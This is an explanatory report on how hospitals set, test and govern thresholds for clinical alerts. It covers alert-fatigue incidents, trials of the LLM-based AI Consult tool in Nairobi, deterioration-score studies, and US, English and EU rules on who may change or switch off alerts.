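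The override rate can't reveal this problem either. A hospital could instead use a silent trial to identify patients the model would have missed before launch, then compare how quickly staff treated them with how quickly they treat patients the model misses after launch. If treatment has become slower, staff may be relying too much on the alert, although a change in staffing or in the mix of patients could also slow it.

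The absence of an alert is especially risky when staff don't know what the system checks. In the Iwate survey, 5 of the 12 hospitals whose pharmacy systems could check allergies had switched that check off. Only 7 of the 33 hospitals with pharmacist alerts had a manual that clearly stated what the alerts covered. A new pharmacist could easily assume that no alert meant no allergy, even though the check was switched off.

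### The overdose in San Francisco

In July 2013, a 16-year-old at a children's hospital in San Francisco swallowed 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one, after a doctor and a pharmacist had both dismissed a warning. He had a rare genetic disease but was there for a routine colonoscopy, according to HealthLeaders' *How medical tech gave a patient a massive overdose* (2015). Robert Wachter, a professor of medicine at UCSF, which runs the hospital, later investigated the case for the book *The Digital Doctor*.

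1. A doctor in training ordered the antibiotic Septra. The pharmacist asked her to change the order so that the dose would be correct, as *Wachter’s Digital Doctor explores the dark side of health IT* recounts.
2. She entered 160, meaning 160 milligrams, or one tablet. But the screen was set to milligrams per kilogram, so the software multiplied 160 by the boy's weight and ordered more than 6,000 milligrams.
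3. An alert told her that this was an overdose, and she clicked out of it. Colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts", according to AHRQ PSNet's *Alert Fatigue*.
4. The pharmacist received an alert too and also clicked out of it.
5. A pharmacy robot collected the 38½ tablets. The hospital had dropped the step in which a pharmacist checked the robot's work, as passages from the book on the blog Rough Type explain.
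6. The nurse thought the dose was large, but the barcode scan confirmed that it matched the order.
7. The boy took all the tablets. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived, as The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor’s office* (2016) reports.

Both alerts were rule-based, and both were correct. A better model or a different threshold would not have helped, because the software had already detected the error. The problem was that correct alerts were hard to pick out among so many others. Wachter's *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* puts the monthly total at 30,000 alerts for the hospital's doctors and 160,000 for its pharmacists, who therefore received more than 5,000 a day. Even Tylenol every four hours for a feverish child set off an alert, according to O'Reilly's *The Doctor*, a chapter of the book.

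Alert fatigue was only one of the causes. The hospital's own investigation also found a complicated ordering program, a busy pharmacy, a nurse working away from her usual ward and problems with the hospital's culture, according to KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015). The barcode scan made things worse by reassuring the nurse, when it could confirm only that the tablets matched the incorrect order.

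Similar failures have happened elsewhere with rule-based alerts. CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a pharmacist who overrode a maximum-dose warning for the heart drug digoxin without calling the doctor, although hospital policy required the call. The patient received ten times the intended dose and died. In AHRQ PSNet's *finding fault default alert*, a doctor in training overrode a warning about the epilepsy drug phenytoin, and the hospital pharmacy probably missed or overrode its own warning. That patient recovered, and the hospital changed the drug's default setting from three doses a day to one.

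Incident reports like these can explain how an override led to harm, but not how often overrides cause harm. Takizawa and colleagues searched a Japanese national database for incidents involving medicines and alerts between 2019 and 2021 and found 66 reports. Staff had bypassed an alert in 13 of them. These figures don't give a rate of harm, because nobody knows how many alerts staff dismissed safely. A hospital investigating such an incident can partly answer that question by using its own log to count how often staff dismissed the same alert in the months before, then reviewing a sample of those dismissals to see how many were right.

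## Trials and before-and-after studies: what alerts change for patients

An alert can be accurate, and staff can respond to it, without patients being better off. Researchers test for benefit by comparing patient outcomes with and without the alert, ideally by randomly assigning which clinicians or wards receive it. They have done this twice for AI Consult, a language-model checker in Kenyan primary care clinics, and the results at first seem to conflict.

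### Three alert levels in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi and sees more than 1,000 patients a day. Its clinicians are mostly clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship instead of a medical degree. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda built AI Consult on GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, with added instructions about Kenyan guidelines and the clinics' own protocols.

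The first version gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The second version runs by itself. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the notes, the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record so far to the model. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action:

- Green means no concerns, and a green tick appears.
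- Yellow means moderate concerns. A bell appears, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical problem. The clinician has to acknowledge a pop-up before continuing, but can then leave the decision as it is.

Penda's first design had only the red pop-ups. The team added yellow because many problems were worth raising but did not justify an interruption. It added the green tick because clinicians who saw nothing would wait in case an alert was still coming.

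The prompt defines each colour for each part of the visit and includes examples of red, yellow and green responses. Like the Chinese prescription checker, the system has no numerical score to adjust, so staff changed the threshold by rewriting the definitions and examples, then watched how clinicians responded to the alerts.

Penda's team treated missing vital signs more strictly than incomplete histories. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, continued to trigger red alerts because clinicians need them to choose tests and reach a diagnosis. Early versions also gave red alerts for incomplete histories. The model's requests for more detail were not unreasonable, but meeting them all would have drastically changed how Penda's clinicians document a visit, so the team made the threshold for histories more lenient. The team reached these settings by trial and error with clinicians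 rather than by calculation, but they fit the threshold formula, since measuring a pulse takes little time and can change the whole diagnosis, while one more question about the history often changes nothing.

Penda designed AI Consult so that another model can replace GPT-4o. Because the prompt sets the alert threshold in words, a new model may apply it differently and send more or fewer red alerts. A clinic that changes the model should therefore check the alert rate again, as it would after changing the threshold.

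Some excess alerts came from the timing of the software's checks, not from the threshold. In testing, a red alert about an earlier field could appear while a clinician was still typing the notes. Acknowledging that alert made the software check the half-written notes as if they were finished and send another red alert. Engineers fixed this by changing what triggers a check.

### The "left in red" rate

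Penda's main measure of whether clinicians act on alerts is the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the model's last response in at least one category was red. If a clinician corrects the problem, the software checks again and will probably return yellow or green, so the visit would no longer count. The rate depends on the final record, not on which button the clinician pressed.

From 30 January 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each clinic. For the other half, the tool ran without showing its alerts, as in a silent trial, so Penda could calculate a "left in red" rate for both groups.

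At first, the rate was 35% to 40% in both. Penda's reviewers found that the red alerts were generally sound, so false alerts were not the main reason. Staff who watched clinicians found that the system had slowed down as more people used it, and responses often came too late. Some clinicians also wrote up visits after patients had collected their medicines. Others may have seen the alerts and ignored them.

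Engineers cut the software's average response time to under three seconds. In March, Penda began a campaign to get clinicians to use the tool. Respected colleagues at each clinic gave weekly coaching, and leaders presented real cases in which a red alert had improved care. Clinicians were also shown their own "left in red" rate and how they ranked among their peers, by tenths, which surprised many of them. The rate fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the other group. Both groups had the same red threshold, so a more lenient threshold cannot explain the gap.

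Not all clinicians improved. The rate for the clinician at the tenth percentile fell from 20% to zero, but among those with the highest rates it rose again towards the end. Korom and colleagues suspect that these clinicians had generally lost interest.

Clinicians with the tool also changed their habits and so triggered fewer red alerts. The share of visits in which the model's first response was red in at least one category fell from 45% to 35% in their group, and stayed between 45% and 50% in the other. Alerts still interrupted clinicians with the tool in at least a third of visits.

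A clinician could lower the left in red rate by writing what the model wants to read without treating patients any better. To check whether the colours meant anything, the researchers compared them with the judgments of independent doctors who read the records:

| Part of the visit | Error rate when left in red | Left in yellow | Left in green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 33% | 23% | 15% |
| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
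| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

The colours matched the doctors' judgments for history, diagnosis and treatment, but not for tests, where green visits had as many errors as red ones. Even for treatment, the doctors found an error in a third of the visits left in green. The "left in red" rate excludes these missed cases. But the doctors often disagreed with one another about what was an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29), so some of these errors are debatable.

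### What the 2025 study found

The study covered 106 clinicians at 15 clinics and, by its headline count, 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. These are the results for 1 March to 18 April, after the first month:

| Kind of error | Relative reduction | 95% confidence interval | Visits per error avoided |
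|---|---|---|---|
| History | 32% | 22% to 41% | 11 |
| Tests | 10% | 1% to 19% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 7% to 24% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 7% to 18% | 14 |

Based on these figures, diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. During the first month, the reductions were only 6% and 4%, and both could have been due to chance. The coaching probably helped, but the software also became faster and clinicians had more practice, so the study can't separate these causes.

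The extra care lengthened the median visit from 13.0 minutes without the tool to 16.4 minutes with it, which could add about an hour to a day with 20 patients. The difference was largest in visits where the model had responded many times.

The main weakness is that the doctors judged the written record. AI Consult encourages clinicians to write more, and by the end the median note was 600 characters with the tool and 490 without. If a clinician without the tool gave good advice but did not write it down, a reviewer could count that as an error. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect fuller notes rather than better care.

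OpenAI funded the study, helped analyse the data and selected the reviewing doctors. The reviewers did not know which group each visit belonged to, so they could not easily have favoured the tool, but an independent study would be more convincing.

Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39% of patients answered the follow-up call. Seeking care elsewhere was a poor measure of quality, because patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek it (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

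Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, including one death in each group. The patient who died in the comparison group, where alerts were hidden, was a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse. The model had produced several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs. The patient who died in the group with visible alerts was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. Several red alerts recommended oxygen, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts did not yet appear reliably. A team that plans to hide alerts for a comparison should decide beforehand whether anyone will watch for the most serious ones.

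In three other reports from the group with the tool, the model failed to suggest a safer course, so following alerts more closely would not have helped these patients. In one of these reports, a clinician prescribed a drug that is unsafe in the first three months of pregnancy.

### The randomised trial

A randomised trial focused on patient outcomes began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first study ended. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial assigned 52 clinical officers to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The analysis included 9,347 of the 9,691 patients enrolled.

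The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. It included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and harms such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two doctors then judged each reported event independently, without knowing which group the patient was in.

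Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77), but the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) included 1, so the trial did not show a benefit.

The raw and adjusted results probably differ in direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic saw 23% of the tool group and 9% of the other patients, while the Pipeline clinic saw 2% and 13%. If treatment fails more often at clinics that saw a larger share of the tool group than of the other patients, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is. The within-clinic estimate favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. The adjusted difference was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1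 more.

The trial also had an expert panel review 1,000 red alerts in detail. The panel judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel judged the clinicians' decision unjustified in 716 cases.

Only 232 of the 1,000 alerts had no effect on the clinician's decision, so clinicians had followed at least part of the advice in at least 484 of the 716 unjustified cases. A log that recorded only overrides could count all 484 as successes. But a left-in-red rate of zero would be a bad target, because clinicians would then also be following the 4% of alerts with poor advice.

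### How both results can be true

The two studies' findings are more similar than their headlines suggest. In the trial, reviewers rated 2,000 records, and those written with the tool again scored higher. With the tool, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.7 times as high for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. Neither study showed a clear change in patient outcomes.

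Most patients in primary care recover even if the clinician makes a mistake. In the 2025 study, reviewers found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool, but in the trial, treatment failed in only 2% of patients seen without it. If every treatment failure came from a treatment error, and the tool prevented 13% of harmful and harmless errors alike, failures would fall from 2.0% to about 1.75%, or by about 2.5 per 1,000 patients.

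Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Under their assumptions about statistical power and how similar patients of the same clinician are, detecting a fall to 1.75% would take around 140,000 patients, about 15 times as many as they enrolled. That smaller fall, a reduction of about 13%, is also well inside their confidence interval. The results make a halving of treatment failures unlikely, but the trial was too small to distinguish a small benefit from none.

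Several other differences may have made the effect smaller in the trial:

- The trial added no incentives to use the tool, whereas the 2025 results came from a period of coaching and peer comparison.
- The researchers randomised clinicians again for the trial, so some of those in the comparison group had probably just spent 11 weeks with the tool. If they kept the habits they had learned, the groups would have been more alike.
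- Clinicians in both groups worked in the same clinics and could share advice.

Another possibility is that the tool improves records more than care. The trial found no clear difference in antibiotic use for fever, in malaria treatment or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure, although some of these comparisons were small. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run, but this analysis was unplanned.

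The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the research. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

A clinic could reasonably use such a tool to improve clinicians' decisions and records, but this evidence does not justify promising patients fewer bad outcomes. A benefit is easier to detect among patients at much higher risk, such as those who trigger deterioration alerts in hospital.

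### Automatic calls at a score of 60

When a patient on an ordinary ward gets worse, a nurse or doctor usually has to call the rapid response team, critical care staff who come to the bedside. RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, set up its software to alert the team directly, using Epic's Deterioration Index. This model scores each patient's risk of serious decline from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes.

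According to Becker's Hospital Review, a committee first tested how often the alert fired and whether it fired for the right patients. After correcting for "oversensitivity", it set green for scores up to 30, yellow for 31 to 59 and red for 60 and above. A red score sends a text to the team's phones with the main reason for the alert. The committee chose to alert the team rather than the bedside nurse to save nurses work and avoid delays.

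Nahass and colleagues published the results in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that the study covered 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. Mortality among these patients fell from 23.1% before the alert to 18.6% afterwards (adjusted odds ratio 0.82). The share of stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, but transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

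Some of the fall in deaths came from a change in the patients. Without adjustment, the odds ratio would be about 0.76. Applying the adjusted odds ratio to the original death rate of 23.1% gives a rate of about 19.8%, so the fall linked to the alert is about 3.3 percentage points, rather than 4.5. That would still be about one death avoided for every 30 high-risk patients, a large effect if the alert and the response to it caused the fall.

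The extra calls alone are unlikely to explain an effect this large. Calls rose by 12.2 per 100 stays and deaths fell by about 3.3, so more than one in four extra calls would have had to prevent a death. Some patients may have benefited because a call that would have happened anyway came sooner. Other changes at the hospitals may also have contributed.

To check for such changes, the researchers looked at patients with scores of 55 to 59, who did not trigger an automatic call. After adjustment, deaths in this group did not change. If better care throughout the hospitals had caused the improvement, these patients should have benefited too. The same yellow and red system also covered them, and their hospitals had trained staff to use it, so the result is some evidence that the automatic call itself mattered.

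But the comparison group had a far lower death rate, which weakens this evidence. A change in the care of the sickest patients, such as better intensive care or earlier moves to a hospice, could lower deaths among patients who scored 60 or higher and barely affect the comparison group. The comparison patients are also not simply milder versions of those who reached 60, because patients whose scores never passed 59 are by definition the ones who did not get worse.

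The second is that a low death rate makes an improvement hard to detect. If 8% of the comparison group had died before the launch (an invented figure), an odds ratio of 0.82 would mean a fall to 6.7%. A study would need about 6,000 such patients in each period to detect that difference reliably. A finding of no significant change therefore does not rule out a real improvement. The more useful test is whether the change above 60 differed from the change below it by more than chance would explain.

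As well as changing the alert, the hospitals trained clinicians and displayed the score in the health record. Andy Anderson, the group's chief medical officer and a co-author of the study, told Southwick (2026), in *Using AI to find patients who are getting sicker quicker*, that the project had shown the need for standardised response teams, fully staffed around the clock. A hospital that copies the threshold of 60 without such a team should not expect the same result. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author, likewise credits "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than the algorithm itself.

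St. Luke's, a Pennsylvania-based health system, uses the same score and threshold but sends the alert to a nurse at a remote monitoring centre. St. Luke's reports that cardiac arrests fell by 34% between 2022 and 2024 and that survival after an arrest rose from 24% to 36%, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *St. Luke’s Health Network uses AI tool to reduce cardiac arrests* (2026). These figures have no comparison group, so they are weaker evidence than the New Jersey study. Hospitals were also recovering from the pandemic over those two years, which could have lowered the number of arrests even without the alert.

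### Patients just above and just below a threshold

Patients who score just below an alert's threshold can be a good comparison group for those who score just above it. If the alert fires at 65, a patient whose score peaks at 65.2 gets it and one whose score peaks at 64.8 does not. The two patients are almost the same, and small chance differences in measurement may decide which side of the threshold each falls on. A sudden jump or drop in bad outcomes exactly at 65 is evidence that the alert, or the response to it, made a difference. Statisticians call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

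*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) used this method at Stanford Hospital in California. At the time, a review had found only one early warning score trial that randomised individual patients, and that trial showed no significant effect on transfers to intensive care. Stanford used Epic's Deterioration Index with a threshold of 65. In a local test, the PPV and sensitivity at that threshold were both about 20%. When the alert fired, the patient's nurse and doctor were supposed to meet and go through a checklist of possible causes, but they did not have to give any particular treatment.

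The analysis had four steps:

1. The researchers took the highest score of each patient's stay, ignoring scores after a serious event.
2. They kept about 950 patients whose highest score was within 7 points of 65, of whom 603 were below it and 350 at or above it.
3. They fitted one line to the outcomes below 65 and another to the outcomes above, giving more weight to patients close to the threshold.
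4. They measured the gap between the two lines at 65.

The outcome was an escalation, meaning a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. At the threshold, the escalation rate was 10.4 percentage points lower with the alert (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1), or about one escalation avoided for every 10 patients alerted. The interval is consistent with anything from one in 5 to one in 125. The alert had no clear effect on deaths. The estimated death rate was 0.4 points lower with the alert, and the interval ran from 6.4 points lower to 5.6 points higher.

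The method fails if patients on either side of the threshold differ in some other way, so the team checked for this. Scores did not bunch on one side of 65, as they might have if staff had adjusted the inputs to trigger or avoid the alert. Patients on both sides were similar in age and in their other illnesses. The team also repeated the analysis on patients whose scores staff could not see, and found no significant gap. These checks make the result more believable than one from a simple before-and-after comparison. The result still depends somewhat on how many patients the analysis includes, because the confidence interval includes zero when the range extends more than 9 points from the threshold.

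This design is particularly useful for setting thresholds because it measures the alert's effect on patients at the threshold, the ones a small change would affect. If the alert clearly helps patients with scores near 65, a hospital has reason to consider a slightly lower threshold. If it doesn't help them, a higher threshold may save work without harming anyone. The result applies only near 65, so it can't show whether patients with scores of 55 would benefit.

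Lowering the threshold would also mean more meetings for nurses and doctors. At Stanford, 771 patients reached the alert threshold of 65 during the study, and another 603 came within 7 points of it, so a threshold of 58 would increase the number of patients with an alert by 78%. Staff might then give each meeting less attention, and the benefit measured at 65 might shrink.

The New Jersey hospitals could use the same method by comparing patients whose scores peaked just below 60 with patients whose scores just reached it. The death rates of these two groups would be much closer than those in the published comparison. The hospitals would need to use deaths as the outcome, because the Stanford study counts each rapid response call as a bad outcome and the New Jersey alert is meant to increase those calls.

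### A score with no pop-up

CONCERN, another early warning system for hospital wards, displays a colour-coded score without interrupting staff. It relies on nurses' documentation rather than mainly on vital signs and laboratory results. NEJM Journal Watch describes a trial that randomised 74 hospital units in two health systems, with about 60,000 admissions. In units with the system, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, a difference of one fewer death per 250 patients. Stays were also shorter in units with the system.

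A 42% lower death rate is a very large effect for a passive display. Random assignment makes this result harder to dismiss than the before-and-after results, but the trial randomised units rather than individual patients. With only 74 units, a few that treat unusually sick patients could skew the comparison if they were assigned to the same group by chance, so a second trial would be valuable.

One possible explanation is that nurses check on a patient and write notes more often when they are worried. The nurse may know something is wrong when the doctor does not, and the doctor could learn of the nurse's concern from a colour that both can see.

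A passive score still has thresholds, because someone decides where green becomes yellow and yellow becomes red. Wrongly showing a patient in yellow is less disruptive than a mistaken pop-up because it interrupts nobody, but staff may not look at the screen. The trial compared the display with usual care, not an interruptive alert, so it can't show whether the display or the alert works better.

### The threshold itself remains untested

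None of these studies assigned patients, clinicians or wards to different thresholds. Penda changed its red level during the first month, but it did so for both groups at once. RWJBarnabas adjusted its colour bands before the launch and then kept the red level at 60. Stanford's study comes closest to comparing thresholds, because it measured the effect of the alert at one threshold, but it did not try another.

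Two health systems set the alert threshold at 60 and one set it at 65. Comparing their results cannot show whether the threshold caused any difference, because they also sent the alert to different people, asked for different responses and measured different outcomes.

A hospital could directly test whether to set a threshold at 60 or 65 by randomly deciding whether to send an alert for patients who reach 60 but have not yet reached 65. Staff would be alerted as usual about everyone at 65 and above. The two policies differ only for the patients in between, so the trial would need to follow only those patients to show whether the extra alerts help them.

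A trial that assigned individual patients to one threshold or the other would not show whether the extra alerts make staff slower to respond to other patients, because the same nurses and doctors would look after both groups. To measure that, the hospital would have to assign whole wards to each threshold and compare the outcomes of all their patients, including those who never triggered an alert. Such a trial would need many more patients, probably from several hospitals.

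## Rules and hospital policies: who may set, change or switch off an alert

No trial has shown which threshold is best for patients, so setting one requires judgment, and laws and standards rarely specify who decides. The main American, English and European documents regulate the company that makes the software or require the hospital to manage the software's risks. Clinicians usually have the authority to decide only if hospital policy grants it.

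### American rules

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates alert software if it counts as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a non-binding guidance document, explains when software for health professionals does not count as one. It must meet all four of these criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
- It works from ordinary medical information, such as diagnoses and test results.
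- It supports a professional's decision and does not direct it.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

Drug interaction and allergy warnings meet the third criterion and can fall outside the device rules if they also meet the others. Urgent alerts fail the fourth criterion because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning behind them. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease from data such as weight, smoking and blood pressure, but it would treat the same software as a device if it predicted an event in the next 24 hours. By this reasoning, software that warns of sepsis within four hours would normally be a device, while a model that sorts a pharmacist's non-urgent review queue might not be.

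Even if an alert counts as a device, the FDA may not have examined it. An earlier version of the guidance, from 2022, gave a sepsis alarm as an example of a device, but MedTech Dive reported that neither Epic nor its competitor Cerner had FDA clearance for its sepsis tool at the time.

The guidance gives hospital clinicians no say over the threshold. It recommends that makers of non-device software describe in plain language how they developed and tested it, and that the software flag missing or unexpected data. This information helps a clinician decide whether to believe a particular alert.

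A second set of rules covers electronic health records. Hospitals must use certified software to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments, and 99% of hospitals had a certified record system in 2024, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). The certification criterion *Decision support interventions* (2024) requires the software to let "a limited set of identified users" configure and activate alerts. The hospital decides whether those users are doctors, pharmacists or technicians, so in practice whoever has the access rights can end up making decisions about alerts.

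The criterion also requires vendors to provide information about any predictive model they supply, including its intended use, known risks and test results. Vendors can mark some of the most useful items as unavailable, such as external tests and performance on the hospital's own data. The requirement to provide this information no longer applies from 28 December 2026. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains that a new rule, HTI-5, removes it, along with the vendor's duty to analyse and reduce the model's risks. ONC, the agency responsible, based its decision partly on developers' reports that most clinical users did not engage with the information. A nurse probably would not use it in the middle of a shift, but it is much more useful to a committee choosing a threshold.

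TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association had asked ONC to keep the criterion unchanged. Hospitals and clinicians objected that they would have to vet AI products themselves, according to Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026). ONC may return to the subject in its next rule, HTI-6.

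HTI-5 keeps a requirement that lets hospitals export users' feedback on alerts, including the action taken, the user, the date and the location. The requirement has only ever covered what it calls evidence-based alerts, which are mostly rule-based, so a hospital has to ask the vendor for the same log for a predictive model.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, has published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) lists the guidance's seven elements, which include governance structures, continuing quality monitoring, staff training and voluntary reporting of safety events. The elements cover how a hospital organises and monitors its use of AI, but do not specify who chooses a threshold.

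CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* for sepsis models is more specific about what to measure. Its measures include the share of sepsis cases the model misses and the reasons clinicians give when they acknowledge an alert, because a change in those reasons may mean the model is getting worse. It also recommends comparing how many falsely flagged patients receive antibiotics when alerts are silent with how many receive them when staff can see the alerts. Each measure has a space for naming the developer or the hospital as the responsible party, but CHAI leaves it blank.

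CHAI also recommends reporting PPV at a sensitivity of 90%. This makes products easier to compare, but hospitals should not set their alert thresholds to reach 90% sensitivity by default. The research cited for that figure concerns sepsis screening in children, and a threshold that catches 90% of cases will produce far more false alerts than one that catches 60%, the level used in the comparison of four health systems.

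### England, the European Union and pharmacists' bodies

England's DCB0160 standard gives a clinician a more definite role by requiring an organisation that deploys health software to appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management. The organisation keeps a log of hazards and writes a safety case, a documented argument that the system is acceptably safe. The same process applies to later changes, so a new threshold that could affect patients should go through it. The officer makes sure the organisation follows the process, but senior management authorises the deployment. The officer therefore has, in effect, a strong right to be consulted, and a hospital could go further by requiring the officer's signature for every change of threshold.

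The EU's AI Act places duties on deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk AI system. As of December 2026, these duties had not yet taken effect for AI in medical devices. Under the Act, a hospital must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also assign oversight to competent people with the authority to carry it out. If the hospital has reason to think the system poses a serious risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the vendor. Setting a threshold outside the range in the vendor's instructions could breach the duty to follow them.

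Professional bodies can only ask hospitals to give their members a role. The American Society of Health-System Pharmacists wants pharmacists to take part in designing, validating, introducing and evaluating AI that affects the use of medicines. A pharmacist can cite this position when asking for a seat on the committee, but a hospital can legally refuse.

### Dividing the work inside a hospital

Since the rules leave so much open, a hospital needs its own written policy. Wu and colleagues require every automated process to have a named owner and a route for passing on problems. The policy could divide the work on medication alerts like this:

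| Task | Who decides or does it | Who else takes part |
|---|---|---|
| Propose how many false alerts are acceptable per real case | Clinical owner | Nurses, pharmacists, prescribers, patients |
| Approve the threshold | Pharmacy committee | Clinical owner, informatics staff |
| Convert the ratio into a score, test it and keep old versions | Informatics staff | Vendor |
| Suspend an alert that is malfunctioning | Informatics lead on call | Clinical owner, informed at once |
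| Retire an alert permanently | Pharmacy committee | Departments that receive it |
| Audit missed cases | Clinicians who did not choose the threshold | Pharmacists, informatics staff |
| Give notice of changes to the model | Vendor | Informatics staff |

The pharmacy committee, made up of doctors, pharmacists and nurses, already decides which drugs the hospital stocks and how staff use them. A committee on acutely ill patients could take its place for sepsis or deterioration alerts.

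Suspending an alert and retiring it need separate rules. If a software update makes a warning fire for every patient, someone must be able to suspend it at any hour without calling a meeting. But a temporary suspension can easily become permanent if people forget about it, with the same risk as the switched-off allergy checks in Iwate. To prevent this, hospitals can make every suspension expire after a week unless the committee renews it, and tell staff what the software has stopped checking.

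A clinician should be free to override an alert for a patient but not to switch it off for colleagues. A department that wants an alert removed can apply to the committee, which should review a sample of the overrides before deciding. At Vanderbilt, the users who rarely accepted the suicide-risk alert would have been the wrong people to decide whether to keep it.

The vendor knows the model best, and after HTI-5 an American hospital will depend more on its contract to get that knowledge. Legal 500 advises providers to review their licence and service agreements, and notes commenters' fears that vendors could sell the removed features back as paid extras. For an AI alert, the contract should give the hospital:

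- every patient's scores and the times they were calculated, including scores below the threshold
- the data the model had at each of those times
- sensitivity, PPV and alert counts at several thresholds
- the right to change the threshold, and the range the vendor supports
- notice before any change to the model, with time for a silent test
- a log of alerts and responses that it can export.

Without the scores below the threshold, auditors cannot tell whether a missed patient came close to triggering an alert.

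### Changing a threshold step by step

ClinGuard, a proposal from Duke University that nobody has tried in live care, includes one of the more detailed procedures for setting a cutoff. Wu and colleagues designed ClinGuard for AI agents that coordinate care, for instance by arranging a place in a nursing facility. A separate layer of fixed rules checks each action an agent proposes, then approves it, sends it back, blocks it or passes it to a person.

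Hospitals can adapt the same steps to a clinical alert. In the earlier audit example, 40 of the year's 500 patients just below the threshold were missed cases. Suppose the clinical owner wants to lower the threshold to include all 500.

1. **Silent running.** Wu and colleagues start with a cautious cutoff, record every result and let the system take no action. The hospital would run the lower threshold silently while the existing alert continues as usual.
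2. **Collecting cases.** They suggest a few hundred cases per process and unit as a working minimum, and caution that this number has not been validated. The hospital would need about seven months to collect 300 of the extra patients, of whom about 24 would be real cases.
3. **Independent adjudication.** Clinicians who did not design the process review a sample with extra cases near the cutoff. The team keeps a record of their disagreements, because these may show that the definition of a real case is unclear.
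4. **A documented choice.** The owner weighs the alert burden against the missed cases and writes down the chosen value and the reasons. Here, the audit's figure of 11.5 false alerts per extra case is within the 19 the team accepts. The record also names the approver, the unit, the permitted range and the sample.
5. **Launch and monitoring.** The new threshold goes live after a review. If a measure of alert fatigue, such as the override rate, crosses a preset limit, the threshold returns to silent running, and clinicians must adjudicate new cases before it can go live again.
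6. **Recalibration.** A new model, policy or process makes the old results invalid, and the team starts again.

A safety and operations board must approve changes to a cutoff, and the software rejects any value outside the permitted range. The team also reruns stored cases to see which results would change. Any action the system would newly block needs a review, and a named person must approve any action it would newly allow. Similarly, if a hospital wanted to raise an alert's threshold, someone would have to approve the loss of warnings for the patients affected.

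ClinGuard requires a higher confidence cutoff for riskier actions, because a person takes over when confidence is below the cutoff. A hospital that applies this procedure to alerts needs a lower threshold for more serious events, because a patient below the threshold may get no extra attention at all.

When an agent that arranges nursing places runs silently, staff do the work themselves. If the hospital silenced its whole alert, however, it would lose about 10 correct warnings a month, so it should silence only the new threshold and go back to the old one.

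The limit on overrides also has to suit the new threshold. Suppose staff override every false alert and no correct ones. At the old threshold they would override 380 of 500 alerts, or 76%. At the new one they would override 840 of 1,000, or 84%. An 80% limit would then return the alert to silent running even though staff had responded correctly every time. A limit on unjustified overrides only, estimated by reviewing a sample, would avoid this but take more work.

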